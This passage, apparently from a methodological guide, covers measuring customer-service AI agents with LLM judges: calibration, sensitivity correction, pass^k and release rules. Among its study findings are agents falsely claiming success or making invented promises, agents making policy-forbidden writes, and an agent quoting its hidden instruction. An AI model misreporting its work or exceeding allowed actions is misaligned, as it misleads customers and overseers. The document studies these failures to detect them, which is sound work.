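Kappa fell because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which made agreement by chance more likely. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%. Kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the annotators closed:

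(74.2 − 62.8) / (100 − 62.8) = 0.31.

The two annotators had a kappa of 0.686 on task correctness, so they weren't careless. It is hard to judge consistently whether an agent complied with a whole policy, and the final compliance labels depend heavily on how the annotators settled their disagreements. The LLM judges' low scores on compliance may therefore reflect a poorly defined question as much as poor judges.

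### How far Im's results apply

The two annotators were Im, who designed the study and built the write check, and a colleague at the same company. Neither could see the graders' verdicts or the answer keys while labelling, and the main results on task correctness held when Im used only the labels they had agreed on from the start. Still, annotators from outside the company would have been a stronger check.

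All three judge models came from OpenAI and used the same basic prompt. The agents ran on older models, which fail far more often than current ones. A judge that passes nearly everything looks more accurate when most episodes are correct, even though it is no better at finding failures. There were also few forbidden writes. If GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of 11 episodes with forbidden writes, its true pass rate for them could plausibly be from about a quarter to four fifths.

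Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.6 Sol. They may judge better, but I wouldn't assume so, because switching from gpt-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol replaced many of the false passes with false fails.

### When the agent claims success

Advani also tested whether judges can spot false successes, where an agent wrongly claims to have completed the request. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 295 τ²-bench episodes under five prompts. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani combined into a suspicion score.

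The performance measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine successes score 0.6 and 0.2. The false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

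The best result for any judge and prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same judge scored 0.632 when given the benchmark's full task description, which even the agent didn't have. These results exclude failures that agents admitted to, which the judges found much more suspicious. They therefore support a narrower conclusion than Im draws in citing this work as evidence that judges are poor at identifying failed episodes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also from 2026, describes Advani's finding as a broader version of its own result, which came from one prompt on other data.

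Advani blames the agents' confident closing messages. Three of the judges gave suspicion scores averaging 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. Some of those claims were true, but the pattern also held when Advani compared only failed episodes. The AUROC for picking out false successes from admitted failures was 0.18–0.30, well below guessing, which suggests that the wording of the message influenced the judges. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the best AUROC was still only 0.605 when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tool results.

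A much simpler program, which learned word patterns from labelled episodes, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If staff could review 10% of episodes, this program would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the episodes it flagged would be false alarms. The program also depended on each domain's vocabulary, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it learned from airline episodes and scored shop episodes, or the reverse.

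These results assume the benchmark's scoring is correct. Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit found that τ²-bench had marked some correct episodes as failures, so some of Advani's "false successes" may have been real successes. That would make the judges look worse than they were, though it's unclear by how much.

### Wrong arguments, invented tools and missing evidence

LLM judges can also miss errors in tool calls. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses the term "argument blindness" for overlooking a wrong value in a call, and "hallucination blindness" for overlooking a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It describes tests for both but reports no results for agents. Other researchers have planted similar errors, and their results suggest that detection depends heavily on what the judge can see and what it has to check.

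Mohammadi (2026) built a small support desk for *trajectory-judge*, generated correct episodes with a script, and made 300 faulty versions, each with one planted error. Four of the six kinds of error left the agent's final reply unchanged. In one, the agent looked up the policy for an invented product code, and in another it issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the errors of these four kinds. It flagged the matching correct episodes just as often, because the text it was given was identical in both cases. A test that used only faulty episodes would have wrongly suggested that the judge could detect these errors.

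When the same model was then given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of 100 correct episodes. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the difference between its flag rates for faulty and correct episodes fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

Even the version that checked each step was bad at catching false promises. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply in 50 episodes. The judge flagged one of the four promises every time but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 episodes. This is a serious gap for customer service because a false statement alone can cost the company money, as in the Air Canada case. The test also used simple errors in short, scripted episodes, so a judge might well miss more in real conversations. A smaller model did far worse and flagged every correct episode.

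Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same method on agents that work with medical records. Six judges read 416 faulty episodes and the correct episodes they came from. In the table, the gap is the share of faulty episodes flagged minus the share of their originals flagged, in percentage points. The judges received the same instruction in every row.

| What the judge saw | Gap when the final answer was unchanged | Gap when the final answer changed | Correct episodes flagged |
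|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the tool results | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

Showing judges the tool results reduced false alarms the most. Without them, the transcript may show that the agent looked up a booking but not what the booking contained, so the judge can't determine whether the next action was right. Showing judges the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at detecting when the agent had misreported a value from the records. They may have relied on the agent's account instead of checking the record.

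Judges can also struggle when they see an agent's tool calls but have no correct answer to compare them with. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges score planned sequences of tool calls, then compared their scores with those of a program that had the correct sequence. On hard requests, agreement between the judges and the program was 77–82% for most of the models that wrote the plans, while an uninformative judge would average 50%. Larger judges had little advantage. The test checked each call's argument names but not their values, so it can't show whether a judge would notice a refund to the wrong card.

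### Position, length, language and model family

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour the one shown first or the one shown second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this position bias by showing 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from this by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5, although both had a repeatability of almost 0.99. Most of the other judges were within about 6 points of 50%.

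Position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an episode because it is shown first or second, affects teams that ask a judge which of two agents' episodes is better. It doesn't arise in this form when the judge grades a single episode as a pass or a fail.

Length bias, a preference for longer answers, now seems small in ordinary comparisons of text. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges, and for every model the correlation between its choices and the difference in length was below 0.011. But they used only one prompt and didn't test judges on agents' work. On a benchmark where agents worked with personal apps, Advani concluded that judges took long sequences of tool calls as a sign of success, even when the agent had only looked things up. A support agent that makes many lookups might get undeserved credit in the same way.

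The judge's reliability can also vary by language. KC tested a 7-billion-parameter judge on pairs in which one answer was a deliberately damaged copy of the other. It chose the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two answers, the judge chose the same answer as before in 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs. The test used only ten original answers per language, and larger judges may do better. Still, a company that serves customers in several languages has reason to check its judge in each of them.

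A judge may also favour output from its own model family. Earlier studies found this in ordinary text, and Verma and colleagues found a sign of it in tool calls. When GPT-5.4 judged the order of its own calls, its bias was 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for calls by other models. They noticed this only after the experiment and couldn't rule out other causes.

In Im's study, some of the main judge's leniency could also be a preference for agents from its own model family. The judge, gpt-4.1-mini, was one of the two models behind the agents, and the other agent model came from the same family. The study included no judges or agents from other companies, so we can't distinguish this preference from a general tendency to pass episodes.

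### Where judges agree with people

Judges do much better when they check one specific requirement. A list of such requirements is called a rubric. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues collected 2,458 cases from research reports and coding episodes, each with one requirement and a human label for whether the output met it. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on requirements the output met and its accuracy on those it didn't, so a judge that passed everything would get 50%.

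| | Research reports | Coding episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best LLM judges were about as accurate as the human annotators, even on coding episodes that averaged nearly 50,000 tokens. The comparison probably favours the annotators slightly, because the final labels came from resolving disagreements between their own answers.

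In the coding episodes, requirements about tool use and rules tended to be the hardest for judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% overall but 72.1% on tool use. In one simplified example, a hidden instruction told the agent never to reveal secret keys or mention the instruction itself. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but quoted the instruction. This broke the requirement not to reveal hidden instructions, but the judge passed the agent because it hadn't revealed the key. A customer-service judge could similarly pass an agent that correctly refuses a refund but gives the customer a false reason.

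Peng and colleagues found that judges mainly erred in two ways, either accepting partial evidence as proof that the output met the whole requirement or adding conditions that the requirement didn't contain. On the coding episodes, GPT-5.4 tended to add conditions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 more often overlooked missing steps. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been adding conditions when it marked 40 of Im's 55 correct episodes as failures, though Im doesn't analyse why it did so.

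LLM judges have achieved other good results, mostly on questions with a definite answer. In Norman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench, a set of maths, coding and other problems labelled for correctness. None of the 21 judges exceeded 0.511 on MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers people preferred. The judges' rankings also differed between the two benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B coming fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge's score on a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it will grade a company's own conversations.

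The studies with good results differ from Im's in their tasks, models and prompts, so we can't tell from them exactly why Im's judges did so badly. But some evidence suggests that the question was too broad. When Peng and colleagues asked judges to check four or five requirements of a coding episode in one call instead of one at a time, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten percentage points. A judge deciding whether an agent followed an entire airline policy must check many more requirements at once.

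## Calibrating an LLM judge against human labels

Calibrating an LLM judge means comparing its verdicts with human labels on the same episodes. A team needs to do this before relying on the judge, to learn how often it is wrong and in which direction. The results show whether the judge's instructions need rewriting and provide the numbers for correcting its reported failure rate.

### One question per judge

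Judges do best when they check a single requirement, so each one should answer one narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer agreed to a booking change before the agent made it.

Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of the requirements in their source material before labelling began, because they were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on information the annotators didn't have. Some required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. A support team would make the same mistake if it asked whether the agent offered the best flight when the episode doesn't record which flights were available.

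The instructions should also specify what evidence the judge should use and how it should answer when a question doesn't apply. For instance, if the agent didn't write any data, code can skip the question about consent.

A judge's verdict is also useless if nothing acts on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in Singapore in *Catching One in Five*. The agent's judge scored intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation. For 113 of them, it marked down brand voice because it had no category for such faults. The program that passed or failed each conversation didn't read the scores, so all 220 passed.

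### Labelled examples and separate sets

The labelling might go as follows.

1. **Draw the episodes.** Take a random sample. If failures are rare, add some known ones, but keep them separate, because only the random sample shows how common failures are.
2. **Label them.** Have two or three people who know the policy answer the question for each episode without seeing the judge's verdict, and write a sentence or two explaining why.
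3. **Settle the disagreements** by majority vote or by rereading the evidence. If there are many, rewrite the question and start again.
4. **Split the labels** into a set for writing the judge's prompt, a set for choosing between prompts and a set for the final test. All runs of one scenario belong in the same set, or the final test will contain near copies of the tuning examples.
5. **Run the final test** and compare the judge with a program that always gives the commonest answer.

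A single annotator isn't enough. When two annotators read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found faults in 15 and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real fault. Peng and colleagues had two groups label every case independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the labeling took about 500 hours in total, or 12 minutes per case.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even glancing at the judge's disagreements with human labels on the final test set and adjusting the prompt counts as tuning. The judge then fits those particular examples, so its measured error rate is too low.

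### Nubank's five judges

Gupta and colleagues followed much the same procedure for Nubank's card-delivery agent. Three operations analysts labelled each conversation and wrote down their reasons, and the majority decided the final label. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, started with a short handwritten prompt, which a program called GEPA then rewrote. Nubank used 40% of the labels to improve the prompts, 30% to choose between them and 30% for the final test.

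| What the judge checks | Labelled examples | Always the commonest answer | Handwritten prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.11% | 77.78% | 82.00% |
| Collecting the delivery address | 90 | 77.78% | 68.88% | 88.89% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 56.62% | 58.07% | 73.01% |
| Concise replies | 246 | 51.11% | 74.00% | 76.89% |
| Complete resolution | 90 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

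On the address question, the handwritten prompt scored 68.88%, which was worse than always giving the most common answer. Without that comparison, the score might have looked like a reasonable start. On the delivery data, the rewritten prompt raised the judge's score by 15 points, but the judge was still wrong about more than a quarter of the conversations.

The 88.89% accuracy is uncertain because, with 90 labels, the final test had only about 27 conversations. That means the judge got 24 right, when always choosing the most common answer would have got 21. Gupta and colleagues give a margin of ±0.00, but this covers only repeated runs on the same conversations. Allowing for the choice of conversations, the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 96%. Only about six of the 27 had the rarer answer, and the judge could have got half of those wrong with its three errors. Gupta and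 colleagues say a few hundred good labels are enough, which seems fair for the larger sets but not for this one.

The handwritten address prompt had about 12 lines. It led the judge to fail agents in conversations where nobody needed a new card, and in conversations where the customer had confirmed the address on file. It also required an "extra detail" about the address without defining one. The rewritten prompt has about 80 lines and four steps:

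1. Does the customer need a replacement card? If not, pass.
2. Will the bank send a physical card? If not, pass.
3. Has the customer confirmed the address on file? If so, pass.
4. Otherwise, did the agent ask for the street, number, city, state and postal code, plus a detail such as the apartment or a landmark? It also passes if the customer supplied all of this unprompted.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

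GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves prompts by trial and error and leaves the model itself unchanged. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the method, which works like this for a judge:

1. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every example in the selection set and puts it in a pool.
2. It takes a prompt from the pool and runs the judge on a few tuning examples, three at a time in Nubank's case.
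3. A second model reads the judge's reasoning and verdicts, the correct labels and the analysts' reasons, then rewrites the prompt. Nubank used GPT-5.1 for this.
4. If the new prompt scores higher on those few examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
5. When the budget runs out, after about 500 rounds at Nubank, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

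In step 2, GEPA finds the prompts that score highest on each example and favours those that lead on many examples, rather than simply taking the one with the best average. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore stay in the pool if it is the only one that handles some unusual case, and later prompts can build on it.

The analysts' reasons matter because a "fail" label doesn't identify the error. If an analyst explains that the agent asked for the "full address" without mentioning the postal code, the second model can turn that into a rule. It can also turn an analyst's mistake into a rule. The final test won't reveal a mistake that all the analysts share, because they also provide the labels for that test.

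### Agreement between judges

Gupta and colleagues also ran seven models as judges and measured how well each pair agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of episodes on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Suppose one rater marks every episode as a fail and the other marks 60% as fails. They agree on 60% of episodes, but chance agreement is also 60% (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4), so kappa is 0.

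Something like this happened at Nubank on the question about reissuing cards. With the handwritten prompt, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict on every test conversation, and its kappa with GPT-4.1 was 0.00. With the rewritten prompt, kappa rose to 0.745. (The 0.00 is hard to reconcile with the accuracy table. The two answers were almost equally common, so a judge that always gave the same one would have been right about half the time, not 77.78%.)

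The rise suggests that the new prompt is clearer, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because models that follow the same prompt will also repeat its mistakes. On this question, GPT-5 and o3 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.950, while GPT-4.1-mini, using the same prompt, still disagreed with the analysts on 18% of conversations.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes for other reasons. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth

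9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be matters of opinion. But a similar pattern appears in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where a panel of three LLM judges repeated 73 of the 84 confident errors made by a different kind of judge model. A team should use disagreement between judges to find unclear questions, and human labels to find out whether the answers are right.

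### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's accuracy hides which kind of error it makes. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 episodes, with these results:

| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 62 | 41 | 103 |
| Correct episode | 18 | 879 | 897 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge misses 41 of the 103 failures, so its sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of correct episodes it passes, is 98%. It agrees with the human labels on 94.1% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.65, but a judge that passed every episode would agree on 89.7%.

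*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the more accurate judge can be the worse choice. In its example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, while judge B has 57% and 92%. B is more accurate, at 90% against 85%, although a program that never flagged anything would score 91.7%. A is better for comparing two AI systems, because a judge shrinks the true difference between their failure rates by a factor of sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. A 10-point difference would show up as 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B. But B may be better if staff have to read every flagged response, since it raises 69 false alarms and A raises 133.

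### Correcting a measured failure rate

On new episodes, the team sees only how many the judge flags. These are the failures it catches plus the correct episodes it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge above flags 8% of episodes, the true failure rate is about

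(0.08 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.58 = 10.3%.

The formula dates from 1978, when epidemiologists needed to estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges and point out that the raw rate can be too high or too low. This judge understates failure rates above about 4.8% and overstates lower ones, so a very good agent would look worse than it is.

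When code has confirmed some violations, the team needs the correction formula only for the remaining episodes. If code finds violations in 5% of episodes and the corrected rate among the rest is 10.3%, the total is 5% + 0.95 × 10.3% = 14.8%. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of a task, combines the two rates this way. It reports the uncorrected estimate and the minimum that code can confirm first, and uses the corrected figure as a secondary check.

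### How much the labels widen the interval

The 60% and 98% are themselves estimates. Suppose they come from 200 labelled episodes, in which the judge flagged 30 of 50 failures and passed 147 of 150 correct episodes, and that the judge then scored 1,000 new ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)².

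In this formula, p is the fraction of n new episodes that the judge flags, and t is the corrected rate. The judge's sensitivity s comes from m₁ episodes that humans labelled as failures, and its specificity c comes from m₀ episodes they labelled as correct. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

If the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the interval would be 7.4% to 13.2%. Allowing for the 200 labels widens it to 5.2% to 15.5%. Judging more episodes shrinks only the first term, so even with an unlimited number the margin would stay at about 4.2 points. (Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which would change the interval to 4.4% to 15.4%.)

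If the team had ignored the judge and had people label 200 random episodes, the margin would have been about 4.2 points, narrower than the 5.1 points from the judge's 1,000 verdicts. Direct labelling often does better. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 pairings of a model and a judge on multiple-choice questions. Only six pairings needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to measure the model's accuracy directly, even without counting the work of finding enough wrong answers to label.

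The labels and the judge work better in combination. A method called prediction-powered inference starts with the failure rate in a random labelled sample. It then looks at whether the judge flags more or fewer episodes in the full set than in the sample, and moves the estimate accordingly. The worse the judge, the less it moves. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

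effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/episodes)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For this judge, ρ² is about 0.42, so 200 labels among 1,000 judged episodes are worth about 300, and the margin falls to 3.4 points. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each agent or version and a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Below 0.2, the judge adds too little to be worth using.

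A judge that agrees well with people still needs the correction. In Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81, but tests on its raw scores found a difference in about 37% of comparisons where none existed. The intended rate was 5%.

None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the human labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes are failures and the annotators find them all but also mark 18 correct episodes as failures. A judge that catches 60 of the real failures will appear to catch about 60 of 118, or 51%. The corrected rate in the example would then rise from 10.3% to 12.2%.

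### When the judge catches few failures

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a poor judge. The small judge in Im's study caught about 8% of wrong episodes and failed 3% of correct ones, so the divisor is 0.08 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.05, and any error in the flagged rate becomes 20 times larger. The corrected failure rate is 40% if that judge flags 5.0% of episodes and 50% if it flags 5.5%. If its specificity is really 96% instead of 97%, the 40% drops to 25%. A few hundred labels are too few to tell these cases apart.

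If the judge flags fewer episodes than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automated test flagged none, while human review found 23 defects. No correction can recover a failure rate from zero flags, so the team has to improve the judge or rely on human labels.

### When to recalibrate

A judge's error rates on one agent may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. One of the judges graded Qwen's answers much better than Gemma's; its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse than Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49). Prediction-powered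 inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly ranked Gemma higher but overstated its lead.

The work needed depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Judge's model or prompt | Run the new judge on the existing labelled episodes |
| Agent's model or instructions | Label a fresh sample of the new agent's episodes |
| Policy or the wording of the question | Relabel the affected episodes, then rerun the judge |
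| Move from simulated to live customers | Label a sample of live conversations |

A new judge needs no new labels unless the team has used the test set to improve its prompt. Error rates can also change without the team doing anything, for example if customers start asking about a new product. It is therefore worth having staff regularly label a small random sample that includes episodes the judge passed, because any failures it missed will be among those.

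## How many runs to do and when to release

Because an agent's results vary from run to run, a score from one run per scenario is partly luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero.

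An agent's total score can also stay the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, one agent scored 52.5% on both runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. Passing a task once doesn't show that the agent can do so repeatedly. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran one agent five times per task, the agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

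### pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this kind of consistency. It is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same scenario, averaged over the scenarios. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs of a scenario, the estimate for that scenario is

C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, that is 56 / 120, or 46.7%.

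The shortcut of raising the pass rate to the power k gives 51.2% here. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this method gives too high an estimate on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

Three agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
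|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes every scenario 90% of the time | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| B: always passes half, passes the other half 80% of the time | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| C: always passes nine tenths, never passes the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For A, pass^8 is 0.9⁸ = 43%. For B, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ = 58%.

A live customer gets only one run, so pass^1 is the better guide to how many conversations will go well. All three agents fail one customer in ten if each scenario is equally common. C's failures are easy to reproduce, and the company can send those requests to staff until it has fixed the failures. It can't do this with A, which could fail on any request.

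Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, a Salesforce engineering article, gives a pass^10 of about one in three for an agent that succeeds 9 times out of 10. That is true of A, but B's pass^10 would be 55%. For a given average pass rate, pass^k is lowest when every scenario has the same pass rate, and real agents' pass rates often vary widely between scenarios. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6% on Sierra's banking scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally hard for it, its pass^4 would have been only 2%.

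### Putting an interval on a pass rate

For scenarios run once each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% interval:

pass rate ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n].

An agent that passes 180 of 200 scenarios has a pass rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94% under the normal approximation. This approximation is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After 20 passes in 20 runs, it gives a margin of error of zero, even though 20 runs can't rule out future failures. The Wilson interval, which *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses for agent tests, gives 84% to 100% for the same 20 runs.

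Repeated runs need a different formula because runs of one scenario are not independent. If the agent misreads a clause about insurance, it will probably misread it on every run. With M scenarios and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average pass rate as

(variance between scenarios + average variance within a scenario / N) / M.

More runs per scenario shrink only the second term. Suppose each of the three agents runs each of 40 scenarios ten times. The correct margin of error is ±2.9 points for A, ±4.2 for B and ±9.3 for C. Treating the 400 runs as independent would give ±2.9 for all three. For C, the nine extra runs of each scenario add no information because they always repeat the first result.

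Some real agents are quite close to C. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results.

These margins apply to the agent's expected score on new scenarios of the same kind, since customers will also bring situations outside the 40 tested. The margin for a score on those 40 alone would depend only on the variation between runs.

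Adding new scenarios usually improves the estimate more than running the same ones again. In an example from Miller where difficulty is spread evenly, going from one run per scenario to four halves the variance, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of scenarios also halves the variance, with half as many total runs. But scenarios take people time to write, and one run per scenario can't measure consistency, so four runs of each is a reasonable default.

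Judging each scenario separately takes far more runs. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 for a set of 50. That would cost $25,000–75,000 at the assumed price of $5–15 per run. However, the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, about 3 cents each, so a team should estimate its own agent's cost per run before ruling out per-scenario testing.

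Scenarios can also be related, like the cancellations at 23 and 25 hours. Miller found that ignoring such links made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size. A team can allow for these links by resampling whole families of related scenarios. A program draws families at random, with repeats allowed, calculates the pass rate, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those pass rates.

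### Comparing two versions

Two versions of an agent should face the same scenarios and the same simulated customer. Suppose the current version passes 176 of 200 scenarios (88%) and the new one passes 182 (91%). If the two versions had faced different scenarios, the 3-point gain would have a margin of error of 6.0 points.

With the same scenarios, the team can count what changed. Say the new version passes 10 scenarios that the current one failed, and fails 4 that it passed. The margin is then

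1.96 × √[(14/200 − 0.03²) / 200] = 3.6 points.

The interval runs from −0.6 to +6.6 points, so the new version is probably better but could be slightly worse. Testing each version on a separate set would take about 2.7 times as many scenarios for the same precision. Even with pairing, a test with this much change between versions would need about 800 scenarios for a 90% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. When each scenario has several runs, the team averages each version's results for that scenario before taking the difference.

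The four scenarios that got worse are worth reading regardless of the total. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model's performance on 104 banking-support tasks before and after further training. Its average pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its pass rate fell on 28 tasks. Many such changes are noise, and only 46 of the 97 increases and decreases were statistically clear.

Testers can find out by rerunning the changed scenarios several times with both versions. Rerunning only the failures and counting any later pass would inflate the score. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each scenario would score 99% on average if each failure were rerun once.

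Comparing many versions raises the chance of finding a false difference. Five versions make ten pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, at least one of the ten may well do so. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing results by question. A simpler safeguard is to pick the best version and test it again on new scenarios.

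### Failures too rare to see

If a serious failure never occurs in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 runs without a failure rule out rates above about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number of runs needed as 299. At a 1% failure rate, a service with 1,000 high-risk conversations a month would have about ten serious failures a month.

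Clean results are even weaker evidence about rarer failures. By Kaur's figures, an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs is 77% as likely to complete 520 runs without a failure as one that fails once in 2,000, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two agents apart.

The 3/n rule requires independent runs, and running each of 10 scenarios 30 times does not give 300 independent runs. An agent might always make a forbidden refund in 5% of high-risk situations and never in the others. Ten randomly chosen high-risk scenarios would include none of those situations 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and repeating them 30 times would not help. If every repeat gives the same result, ten scenarios without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. For rare failures, running 300 different scenarios once each is much better.

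The number of runs needed depends on the agent. In Im's study, 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of shop episodes had a forbidden write. Ten independent episodes would have exposed the problem 88% of the time for the airline but only 8% of the time for the shop.

If an LLM judge catches only 60% of failures and flags none in 300 runs, the upper limit on the true failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7% (1% / 0.6). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a formal test that adjusts the limit for a judge's error rates.

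Failures often cluster in particular kinds of request, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found for language models, so the team can find more by testing variations on requests that have already failed. The failure rate in those variations will overstate the rate across all requests. If even one failure in 1,000 would be unacceptable, programming the tool to block the disallowed write is more practical than running thousands of tests.

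### A release rule fixed in advance

Once people have seen the scores, they can easily find reasons why a failure shouldn't count. The team should therefore write down the scenarios, the number of runs, the graders and the limits before it tests the new version.

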